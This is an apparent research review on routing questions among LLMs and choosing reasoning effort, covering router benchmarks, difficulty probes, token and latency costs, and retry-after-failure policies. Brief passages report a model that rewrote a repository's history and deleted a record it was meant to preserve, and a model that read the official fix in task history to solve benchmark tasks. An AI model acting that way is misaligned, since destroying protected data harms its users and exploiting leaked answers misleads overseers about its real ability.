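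They defend this with their judgement that, even when both models will fail, users would prefer the stronger one to try, and would ask it themselves if they learned that a weaker model had answered. A failed attempt by a strong model may also contain more useful work, which a right-or-wrong score doesn't measure. They treat this part of the method as optional for readers who disagree.

Another argument in its favour is that some "unsolvable" questions can be solved. The researchers ran each model only once per question, so a model with a 10% chance of success would usually appear unable to answer. Grading can also be wrong. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) graded answers to MMLU questions in two ways and found that routing could gain 28.9 points under one grading method and 15.9 under the other.

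Still, these are reasons to measure the benefit more carefully, and the proposed score simply assumes it. A router could earn full credit on the hard questions by sending them to an expensive model, even if that model answered none of them better. In this test, Opus 5 led Gemini 3.7 Flash on the hard questions by 7.2 points, which is within the margin of error of 7.6. The new score also favours routers that respond to difficulty, as the researchers' own router was designed to do.

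The assumption is more doubtful for the choice between reasoning and answering directly. In the first section's example, reasoning on the 170 questions that the model gets wrong either way would cost an extra 7.6 cents per question and produce no more right answers. That might be worth paying only for someone who wants to see a serious attempt.

### Why so many routers perform alike

The difficulty predictor that Wang and colleagues built could only roughly rank questions from unfamiliar benchmarks. The correlation between predicted and true difficulty was +0.28, and ten times more training data did not help. They suggest that the question itself contains too little information about its difficulty. However, their full training set had only 2,508 questions, so a much larger one might still help.

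In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, where each router had to choose the model most likely to answer correctly, regardless of cost. The five best methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. The best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle given advance knowledge of which models would succeed. One of the leading methods simply looked up similar past questions and chose the model that had done best on them.

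They then increased the training data for eight of the methods from about 23,000 questions to 302,371, and used a larger model, trained specifically for routing, to read the questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.24 points, which left the routers 13.27 points below the oracle.

Two leading routers could choose different models for as many as 70% of the questions, but where they differed, each was right about as often as the other. The routers tended to choose the models that were strongest overall, even on questions that only a weaker model answered correctly. Lu and colleagues conclude that the routers had learned how good each model was in general but not which model would answer a particular question correctly.

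Questions that few models could answer made up between 53% and 81% of the gap to the oracle. This is compatible with the Rasch curve, on which the hardest questions gain little, because the curve compares one fixed strong model with one fixed weak model, while the oracle can pick any model that happened to succeed.

Luck accounts for only a small part of the gap. In one collection, Lu and colleagues had nine models answer each question ten times and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were right. About 93% of the gap remained. If models differed only in overall ability, as in the Rasch model, the strongest one would usually be correct whenever any other was, and most of the gap would disappear. The nine models therefore seem to have real strengths on particular questions, but the routers could not detect these strengths from the questions' text. Wang and colleagues found only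 weak signs of such specialisation among their 26 models, so the degree of specialisation may depend on which models a router can choose from.

A router that sees only the question can't realistically be expected to match the oracle. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) separates three quantities: how much an oracle gains by knowing the results, how much the best possible router could gain from the question alone, and how much an actual router gains. The best possible router can never gain more than the oracle. With eight small models, an oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks, and the best router tested achieved between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. How much the best possible router could gain remains unknown, because a better router might still find information that the tested routers missed.

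Li, Zhang and colleagues also found in *LLMRouterBench* that many methods performed alike and that some recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. These findings and those of Lu and colleagues make it less likely that the commercial audit's results come from its particular questions or from the researchers' commercial interests. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt at the question, which is the idea behind escalation.

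### How much a few keywords matter

A router that relies on topic can easily send a question to the wrong model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested three versions of RouteLLM, which were trained on people's preferences between models' answers. The researchers collected simple questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one, so using the strong model should gain nothing. One version still sent every simple coding question and every simple arithmetic question, such as 15 − 62, to the strong model, GPT-4o.

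They then added mathematical or coding keywords to requests on other subjects, such as writing and role-play, that the router had been sending to the weak model. On average, 98% of the decisions changed. The paper gives neither the number of requests nor the keywords, so the exact figure means little, but such a large effect suggests that the router was responding to the words in a request rather than how much work it required. Similarly, the router sent every maths question in a standard benchmark to the strong model at one threshold setting and none at another.

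Two commercial routers from Amazon were less extreme, sending 70% and 64% of the simple arithmetic questions to their stronger models but only 32% and 30% of the simple coding questions. Kassem and colleagues did not report a keyword test for these two. All these routers chose between models from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

### When routing by topic is reasonable

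Defenders of routing by topic can reply that a router doesn't need to measure difficulty if the topic predicts the gain from reasoning. The decision rule supports this reply, since it depends only on that gain and the resources reasoning uses. So does the earlier evidence that written steps help most with mathematics and logic.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model compared answers to different kinds of request, with reasoning on and with it off. On reasoning problems, 16.58% of its judgements were right only with reasoning and 1.72% only without it. On ordinary chat, the two modes were both right on 93.43% of judgements, so reasoning could have corrected at most 6.57%. An operator who knew only a request's category would do well to use reasoning for reasoning problems and direct answers for ordinary chat.

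Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, argues for choosing models by question type. Fourteen models answered 294 questions of seven types, in English, Korean and Hindi. The best single model failed 29 questions that another model answered correctly in both of two runs. Assigning one model to each type recovered 21 of the 29. An assignment that also considered language and cost answered 262 questions correctly for $3.33, while the best single model answered 245 for $7.69.

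Lee chose the models and measured their success on the same questions, which makes the table look better than it would on new questions. Even if all 14 models were equally good, one would come out ahead in each group by luck. Rerunning the whole test with identical settings changed 5.37% of the individual scores. Each type of question also came from a single source, so Lee can't tell whether the table depends on the type of task or on peculiarities of the benchmark.

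A router that relies on topic can choose badly when a topic contains a different mix of questions in use than in training. If the maths questions in a training set are mostly competition problems, the router will learn to use the expensive option for all maths, including 15 − 62. Wang and colleagues found that routing by source beat the random mix at their two lowest budgets, but the advantage disappeared when they charged every answer its model's average price. Routing by source did beat routing by difficulty in one older collection, whose models differed more in their strengths.

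A question's topic may be more useful for deciding when to turn reasoning on than these results suggest. Two strong general-purpose models tend to be good at the same subjects, so knowing the subject does little to help a router choose between them. The benefit of reasoning in a single model, by contrast, varies greatly between arithmetic and reading comprehension. Route to Reason's lead of nearly eight points over a random mix, achieved with one hybrid model, fits this explanation. The commercial audit doesn't test it, because its routers chose among many models and the researchers did not separately compare the two modes of any one model.

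## Whether a model can tell in advance how much reasoning it needs

The case for letting a model decide how much to reason depends on whether it can judge how much reasoning a question needs. There is conflicting evidence on whether models can do this. In *HRBench*, published in May 2026, models that adjusted their own reasoning did better than models with a fixed setting. In a study from October 2026, models that chose an effort level before starting did about as well as choosing at random.

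### Three strategies in HRBench

HRBench covers three strategies and six models with 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. In *self-adjustment*, the prompt tells the model to assess the question's difficulty and to reason thoroughly, briefly or not at all as it answers. In *separate judging*, the model first reads the question with reasoning off or at low effort and returns only a label. Software then runs the question with full reasoning, no reasoning or something in between.

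*Switching* is a form of escalation in which the model first writes a complete answer with reasoning off. If the answer contains hesitant words or, in another version, several tokens with high entropy, the software discards it and the model starts again with reasoning on.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training. The questions are 500 from MATH500, 30 from AIME 2025 and 198 from GPQA, plus two sets of programming tasks.

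| | MATH500 | AIME | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasoning | 85.0% | 70.0% | 54.5% | 21.6% | 23.5% | 40.9% | 16,400 |
| Never reasoning | 86.8% | 53.3% | 53.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 42.4% | 5,500 |
| Self-adjustment | 85.4% | 80.0% | 63.1% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 47.6% | 12,400 |
| Separate judging | 85.8% | 73.3% | 52.0% | 29.9% | 29.2% | 44.1% | 14,300 |
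| Switching on entropy | 84.8% | 63.3% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 32.2% | 45.8% | 21,200 |

Each printed average is about ten points lower than the mean of the five scores in its row. This looks like an error, but the gap is the same in every row, so it does not affect the differences between strategies.

Self-adjustment had the highest average score and used 24% fewer tokens than always reasoning. Choosing at random when to reason, with the same number of tokens, would have scored about 41.5%, six points lower. Separate judging scored about three points higher than random choice would have with the same number of tokens as separate judging.

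The ranking changes with the model. In the next table, the numbers in brackets are thousands of tokens per question.

| Model | Always | Never | Self-adjustment | Separate judging | Switching on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.8% (26.6) | 18.7% (14.0) | 13.2% (29.2) | 14.0% (24.7) | 14.1% (35.3) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9% (16.4) | 42.4% (5.5) | 47.6% (12.4) | 44.1% (14.3) | 45.8% (21.2) |
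| gpt-oss-20B | 36.4% (19.7) | 24.5% (0.8) | 32.9% (4.0) | 29.2% (9.1) | 36.8% (20.4) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 51.5% (13.5) | 27.0% (0.9) | 46.3% (8.2) | 39.2% (7.4) | 43.9% (10.0) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 67.4% (3.2) | 63.7% (1.7) | 74.7% (3.3) | 68.9% (2.7) | 75.8% (4.2) |
| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1T) | 73.9% (8.9) | 72.3% (2.4) | 80.8% (7.4) | 77.8% (7.4) | 74.5% (10.3) |

The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, did best when it never reasoned. With self-adjustment, it was less accurate than that and used more tokens than when it always reasoned. Reasoning raised accuracy most on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, and the latter did best when it always reasoned. On these two models, self-adjustment scored five to six points higher than a random mix with the same number of tokens, but separate judging scored about half a point lower than the random mix.

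The subject made a difference too. With Qwen3.5-9B, self-adjustment was the best strategy in maths and science, and switching was the best in programming.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B for each strategy, using only maths problems. This saved many tokens but raised average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Reinforcement learning cut token use from 14,300 to 5,000 for separate judging, from 12,400 to 8,500 for self-adjustment and from 21,200 to 14,100 for switching. After training, separate judging used fewer tokens than never reasoning, probably because the judge could also choose to cap reasoning at 1,024 to 4,096 tokens.

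### Reasons to doubt the comparison

On AIME, Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 12,800 tokens per problem when "never reasoning", although each answer is a whole number below 1,000. The prompt requires a boxed final answer but doesn't forbid showing work, so the model almost certainly worked through the problems in its visible replies, as other hybrid models do.

*Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) supports this explanation. When the same model answered directly, it solved only 25.6% of GSM8K's grade-school problems and 3.6% of a set of problems from a Harvard–MIT competition. A model that weak at direct answers could not have scored 86.8% on MATH500 without writing out its steps. On maths, HRBench therefore mostly compares writing the steps in one part of the reply with writing them in another.

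The programming scores for always reasoning look too low. HRBench limits each reply to 32,768 tokens, which may have cut off many replies before they reached an answer. S1, an older method in the benchmark, stops the reasoning at 16,384 tokens, which leaves room for an answer. It scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench, twice the score of always reasoning, while using about the same number of tokens. The two scored almost the same on maths and science, so the 32,768-token limit seems to have mattered mainly for programming.

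The limit can't fully explain the low score for always reasoning, because switching had the same limit and scored 43.1%. On LiveCodeBench, answers averaged 5,000 tokens without reasoning and 16,100 with it. Switching used 20,800, nearly the sum of the two, so it probably repeated almost every task with reasoning on. Three uncertain tokens were enough to trigger a restart, and most long answers contain three. Those repeats should have scored about the same as always reasoning, but they scored twice as high. Some other fault probably lowered the score for always reasoning, and switching looks strong in programming mostly because that baseline is weak.

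Without the programming tasks, self-adjustment still has the highest average at 76.2%, compared with 69.8% for always reasoning, 67.9% for switching and 64.4% for never reasoning. Almost all of its lead over always reasoning comes from solving three more AIME problems and answering 17 more GPQA questions correctly.

The wording of the prompt, rather than any choice about when to reason, could explain the GPQA results. Sketch-of-Thought, which asks for terse notes on every question with reasoning off, scored 69.7% on GPQA with 3,200 tokens, while self-adjustment scored 63.1% with 12,200. Sin and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy on another version of GPQA by 15 points just by asking it to justify its answer afterwards, which also involves no choice about when to reason.

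Comparing two more of the older methods tests that choice more directly. Budget-Guidance gives the model the same token budget for every question, while TALE has the model estimate a budget for each one. Budget-Guidance scored 51.4% with 12,400 tokens and TALE scored 51.1% with 13,000, so estimating a budget for each question brought no benefit. Both also beat self-adjustment, which suggests that much of self-adjustment's advantage over always reasoning came from shorter reasoning in general rather than from good judgement about individual questions. Separate judging, at 44.1%, was hardly better than hand-written rules about the question's complexity, which scored 43.7% with slightly fewer tokens.

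### Predicting success from activations

A model might contain information about its chances of answering correctly that it doesn't use when a prompt asks it to choose whether to reason step by step. Researchers look for such information with *linear probes*. As a model reads a question, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A linear probe takes the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using questions where they already know whether the model answered correctly. The probe doesn't change the model.

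Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest kinds. They average the activations over the questions that a model got right, and again over those it got wrong. The probe's direction w is the difference between these averages:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

For a new question with activations h, the score is

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive score means that the activations are closer to the average for right answers.

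Probes for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were trained on trivia questions, then tested on other subjects. The table gives the range of ranking scores across the six models. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The text classifier takes only the question as input.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (familiar) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
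| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On familiar trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so reading the activations helped little. The probe was clearly better on most of the unfamiliar questions. It also usually beat the models' stated confidence, so a model's activations can contain information about its chances of being right that its stated confidence leaves out.

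All three methods were close to chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on GSM8K did better, so the activations contain some information about these problems, but a probe trained on trivia doesn't detect it. This is a serious weakness for deciding when to reason, because reasoning helps most on multi-step maths.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether gpt-oss-20B would solve a maths problem, using its activations from before it started reasoning. They trained a separate probe for each effort level and took the most common of five answers as the model's answer. From low effort to high, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probes' ranking score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the fall may be due to the simplicity of linear probes. They did not test whether a probe trained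 on maths works on programming.

A probe can also predict how hard people find a problem. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained probes on maths problems with human difficulty ratings. The rank correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.82–0.87 for new problems from the same collection but only 0.25–0.47 on MATH500. Within the original collection, the correlation fell to 0.10–0.43 after they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about its first token. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be visible in the question's text.

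The same researchers changed activity in parts of Qwen2.5-7B so that the probe rated problems as harder. The model then wrote 3–15% fewer tokens, although harder problems would seem to need more. In tests with separate data, a similar change made a Llama model write more and a DeepSeek model write less. A model can apparently represent difficulty without using it to set the length of its reasoning.

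### From success to gain

Accurately predicting whether a model will answer correctly can still be a poor guide to when it should reason. Suppose reasoning raises a model's chance of answering question A correctly from 20% to 25%, and question B from 60% to 95%. A probe that predicts success will rate A as harder with or without reasoning, but reasoning helps much more on B.

In HRBench, the separate judge sent 93% of the GPQA questions to full reasoning. The questions were indeed hard, since Qwen3.5-9B got nearly half of them wrong, but always reasoning was only 1.5 points more accurate on GPQA than never reasoning.

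Subtracting one probe's estimate from another's, with one probe for each mode, gives an estimate of the gain, but the two probes' errors can add up. If each estimate can be off by 10 points, the estimated gain could be anywhere from 15 to 55 points for question B and from −15 to 25 for question A. The probe for high effort is also the weaker of the two in the gpt-oss-20B results.

Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router of this kind with a probe for each of five options, three of which are effort levels of gpt-oss-20B. The router applies the decision rule to the probes' predictions. On MATH, it matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20B at high effort and cost 70% less. It is unclear how much of the saving came from choosing well for each question, because the random baseline split the questions equally among the options and did not match the router's cost. On GSM8K, the router's best result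 came from a cheap maths model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, while gpt-oss-20B at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. An operator could get the same result by using the cheap model for every question.

GainRouter and a system by Zheng and Chen both learn to predict the gain directly from a model's activations, and both beat a random mix. This suggests that activations contain some information about the gain, at least for familiar kinds of question.

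### When models choose before they start

In the October study, *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had each model choose an effort level without help from probes. They gave the model a description of a task and a list of effort levels, warned it that more thinking costs more, and asked it to name the lowest level that would still solve the task, in one line and without an explanation. The model then worked at that level for the whole task.

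Seven models chose in advance how much reasoning effort to use on 89 command-line tasks, and their choices had no consistent advantage over assigning effort levels at random. On 44 software-repair tasks, Kimi K3's choices led to the same success rate as random assignment (79.5%) and cost 3.1% less.

The conflict with HRBench is smaller than it first appears. Separate judging is the HRBench strategy most like this one, because the model has to commit before it starts. It also failed to beat a random mix on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, and it led by only about one to four points on the other four models. The results for self-adjustment conflict more clearly, because that strategy beat a random mix by at least five points on most of the models.

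One possible explanation is that a model that adjusts as it goes can respond to what happens in its own working, such as a calculation that leads nowhere. The falling probe scores for gpt-oss-20B fit this explanation because they suggest that much of what determines the result of long reasoning isn't settled at the start. Self-adjustment also beat separate judging by 3 to 7 points on every model except the smallest. But the two strategies use different prompts, and the good results with one budget for all questions suggest that brevity explains part of the difference. In Lee, Yin and colleagues' experiments, the difficulty estimate hardly changed while Qwen2.5-7B was working on an answer, and dropped only at the end. If models learn about difficulty as they work, that probe did not detect it.

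The length of the task could also matter. An exam question contains everything the model needs, but a request to repair a program includes little information about the code the model will find. One effort level also has to cover dozens of steps in a long task, some trivial and some hard. Task length can't explain why separate judging failed on two models in HRBench, where each task was a single question.

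Random variation may have hidden a real effect in the October study, where each model attempted each task once at each effort level. If two ways of assigning effort lead to different outcomes on a quarter of 89 tasks, the margin of error for the difference is about ten percentage points. An advantage as large as the one in HRBench could therefore be missed in any one model, though it should have shown up as a pattern across all seven.

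The token limits also differ. Sun and colleagues allowed 128,000 tokens per reply on AIME and GPQA, four times the HRBench limit, and accuracy mostly rose with effort. With that much room, choosing less reasoning can't help by preventing cut-off answers, as it may have in HRBench. They do not report how well models chose their own effort on AIME and GPQA, which would have been the closest comparison.

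### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, researchers could test the same models on both single questions and long tasks, with length limits high enough that replies are rarely cut off. The models would choose their reasoning effort once, before starting, in one condition, and adjust it as they worked in the other.

Each condition needs a control that uses the same total number of tokens but doesn't let the model choose how to divide them among the questions. The experimenter could record how many tokens the model used on each question, shuffle these amounts among the questions, and rerun the questions with the shuffled amounts as limits. Cutting reasoning short can itself lower accuracy, so another run would have to enforce the original amounts as limits. Both runs would then use the same prompt and the same set of limits, so a difference in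 accuracy would show how well the model matched effort to questions.

If timing matters, only adjusting along the way should beat its shuffled control, and it should do so on both single questions and long tasks. If task length matters, choosing beforehand should beat its control on single questions but not on long tasks. If no condition beats its control, self-adjustment probably did well in HRBench because of its prompt and shorter reasoning. Measuring each difference to within five points would take about 400 questions or tasks if the outcomes differ on a quarter of them.

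The experimenter could also run every question at low and high effort and train a probe to predict the gain from high effort. If the probe succeeded where the models' own choices failed, the information needed to predict the gain would be present before the model starts responding, and developers could train models to use it. If the probe failed too, the case for escalation would be stronger.

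## What routing saves once every cost is counted

Most comparisons so far have measured cost in tokens. To find out whether routing pays, an operator also has to count the router's own call, failed attempts, lost discounts on stored text, the time users spend waiting and the harm from wrong answers. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put most of these into one sum in dollars:

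cost per question = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × E

C is the total price of the model calls the question needs. L is the delay in seconds, and λ_L is the cost of each second. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and λ_E is the loss from a wrong answer. If λ_L is 0, choosing the option with the lowest average cost gives the decision rule from the first section.

One study compared three reasoning models with three others that wrote shorter steps, on hard competition maths. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long. If the delay is ignored, they were still the better choice once a wrong answer cost more than 1 cent (according to the abstract) or 20 cents (according to the results section). When waiting was priced at up to $5 a minute, the threshold rose to about $10. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the example shows that a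 delay can matter far more than the price of tokens.

### Router calls and lost caches

Calling the router is usually cheap. When Sun and colleagues had models choose their own effort level, 12,026 of these choices cost $44, or about 0.4 cents each. That is negligible for a programming task that costs a dollar, but could cancel the saving on a short question.

Losing a cache can cost much more. Providers store their processing of a conversation's earlier text and charge less for reusing it. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites prices for a Claude Sonnet model of $3.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. Reuse can also cut the delay by up to 80%, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026). A router that switches models loses the discount because the new model has to process the conversation itself. Changing Claude's effort level usually loses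 it too, though Anthropic makes an exception by default for Claude Fable 5.1.

Suppose a conversation has reached 50,000 tokens, input costs $8 per million tokens and output costs $40. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price, rereading the conversation costs 4 cents with the cache and 40 cents without it. A switch to lower effort that loses the cache therefore adds 36 cents, and it has to save 9,000 output tokens over the rest of the conversation to break even.

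A router may still need to switch models sometimes. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a router for models that call tools, and compares choosing a model at every turn with choosing only at the first. Choosing once cut costs by 19.2% with caching included, but lowered answer accuracy by 5.74 points. A third policy kept the current model for as long as it seemed likely to succeed, which raised costs by 7.3% because an expensive model with a cache can still cost more than a cheap model without one.

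### Eight models at several effort levels

The previous section cited Sun and colleagues' October 2026 study on models choosing their own effort. The same study has the most detailed figures on what effort costs. It covers three sizes of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers ran each model at three to five effort settings, from reasoning off, where the model allows it, to the highest level they could afford.

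The tests were two sets of single questions and two sets of long tasks. Each model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond four times at each setting. It attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and 44 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro once. The table shows some of the success rates.

| Model and test | Off | Low | High | Highest tested |
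|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, AIME | 7.3% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 64.0% | 81.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Terminal-Bench | 39.3% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3, Terminal-Bench | – | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| Inkling, Terminal-Bench | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

On single questions, most of the improvement usually came from turning reasoning on at all. On long tasks, the models followed no common pattern. Luna kept improving up to the highest reasoning level, Sol and Kimi K3 did best one level below it, and Inkling did best with reasoning off.

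Sun and colleagues estimated unnecessary spending by looking at tasks that a model solved at every setting. In the extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest on these tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the highest level cost 2.51 times as much as low for Sol and 3.04 times as much for Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. Much of the increase was for input, because Sol made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7 and reread the growing record of its work at each call. These ratios measure what a perfect router could save on these tasks. A real router would save less, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks are this easy.

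### Why turning reasoning off can cost more

The same rereading can make an agent more expensive with reasoning off. On tasks that Luna solved at every setting, it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and averaged 21.5 calls rather than 5.4. Turning reasoning off eliminated the reasoning tokens, but input tokens cost $0.0258 per task, compared with $0.0021 at low effort.

If each call adds about the same amount of text and the model rereads all earlier text each time, the total input for n calls is proportional to n(n + 1)/2. Going from 5.4 calls to 21.5 multiplies that total by 14, close to the twelvefold increase in Luna's input bill. A few extra steps caused by bad planning therefore add much more to the bill than the text of those steps alone.

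Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, found a similar effect with Kimi K3 on customer-service, software and other tool-using tasks. Moving from no reasoning to low effort cut total output by 1.48 million tokens and slightly improved the success rate. On two of the benchmarks, the model's visible text and tool calls were about 12 times as long with reasoning off as with it on. Some of the extra output was interpretation of tool results, which the model did within its reasoning when reasoning was on.

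### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model can have a higher success rate at high effort and still fail tasks that it solved at low effort. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall, but failed all four attempts at five that it had solved before. On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When Sol moved from "high" to "xhigh", it failed eight tasks that it had solved before and solved five new ones.

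These losses are weak evidence that extra reasoning does harm, because chance alone would produce many of them. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either level, it has a 25% chance of succeeding at the lower level and failing at the higher one. If Sol's 13 changed results were coin flips, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time.

Sun and colleagues therefore also analysed four runs of each task at each effort level on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. All five models with data still lost some tasks at every step up in effort. Sonnet 5 lost 12 tasks and gained 7 from "high" to "xhigh".

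Chance can still produce losses under this stricter test. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run has a 59% chance of at least one success in four runs and a 41% chance of none, so it will "lose" such a task 24% of the time with no real change in ability. Sun and colleagues say the losses occurred at rates "comparable to chance" and do not claim that higher effort made the model worse at those tasks.

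The test conditions could also account for some losses. Terminal-Bench stops a run when the task's time limit expires, and the scoring for SWE-Bench Pro counts a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than $5. High-effort runs are more likely to hit either limit.

Some failures do look like consequences of doing more. On one task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, it checked its work more but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed.

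Higher effort can also make a model look better than it is. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with a code history that could contain the official fix. On a set of 44 tasks, Sol read that fix in 15.9% of them at low effort and 75.0% at the highest, and it solved 61.4% and 77.3% respectively. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% at both levels.

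### Retrying after a failure

Sun and colleagues compared three ways of choosing effort for each task. Their oracle router picks the cheapest level that succeeded in the recorded runs, so it benefits from luck, like the oracle in the first section. *Self-routing*, in which the model chooses a level before starting, had no consistent advantage over random choice. The third policy, which they call *naïve laddering*, starts at the lowest reasoning level and, if the attempt fails a correctness check, restarts once at the highest level.

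Retrying succeeded at least as often as always using the highest level, for every model on every benchmark. The median saving in API costs was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, retrying raised API costs for four of the eight models.

| Model, Terminal-Bench | Change in API bill | Change including waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | −30.5% | −19.6% |
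| GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8.7% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +88.3% | +54.2% |

Retrying saves money only if the first attempt is cheap, and low-effort attempts aren't always cheap. With DeepSeek, first attempts and retries together cost 88.3% more than running every task at the highest level. The retries alone cannot have cost more than running every task at that level, so the first attempts must have cost at least 88% as much as attempts at that level.

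Hard tasks also reduce the saving. Sol's cost ratio of 2.51 and its 24% failure rate at low effort imply a saving of about 37% under the break-even arithmetic for escalation. The measured saving was less than half that, probably because the tasks that needed a retry cost more than average.

The last column adds the cost of a person's time. Sun and colleagues estimate the waiting time by dividing the number of tokens the model writes by its speed, then multiply it by the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol always solved at its highest level, about six minutes of waiting raises the cost from $1.24 to $4.62. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is too high for jobs that run overnight. It also leaves out the time spent processing input and running tools. A retry repeats much of that work, so leaving it out probably makes retrying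 look better than it should.

### The check and the second attempt

Retrying can never have a lower success rate than the highest level alone, because it keeps every success from the low level and adds every success from the highest. It also gets two attempts instead of the fixed setting's one. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question is right 25% of the time. That rate rises to 44%, without any reasoning, if an outside checker reveals whether the first guess was right and allows another random guess from all four options.

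The highest level is also not always the best fixed setting. Retrying raised Kimi K3's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 73.0% to 84.3%, but using "high" for every task would have reached 80.9%.

Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to test the effect of a second attempt. Every policy in the table allows one retry after a failure. "Highest" means "xhigh" for every model except GLM-5.2, which starts at "high" instead of "low" and goes up to "max". The last column is calculated from their results.

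| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest | Extra cost per additional task solved by starting at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) | $9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) | $16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) | $73 |
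| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) | $127 |

With two attempts per task, starting at the highest level solved more tasks for all five models, but starting low was 10% to 38% cheaper. Which is better depends on how much a solved task is worth. For Luna, starting low makes little sense if a solved programming task is worth more than a dollar, because the low level almost never succeeds. For Sonnet 5, starting at the highest level is worthwhile only if each additional solved task is worth more than about $127.

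All these figures depend on a check that is always right. Sun and colleagues used the benchmarks' own answers and tests, as DART did for programming. Someone who asks a chatbot a science question has no such check, and signals from the attempt itself often don't reveal mistakes the model makes with confidence.

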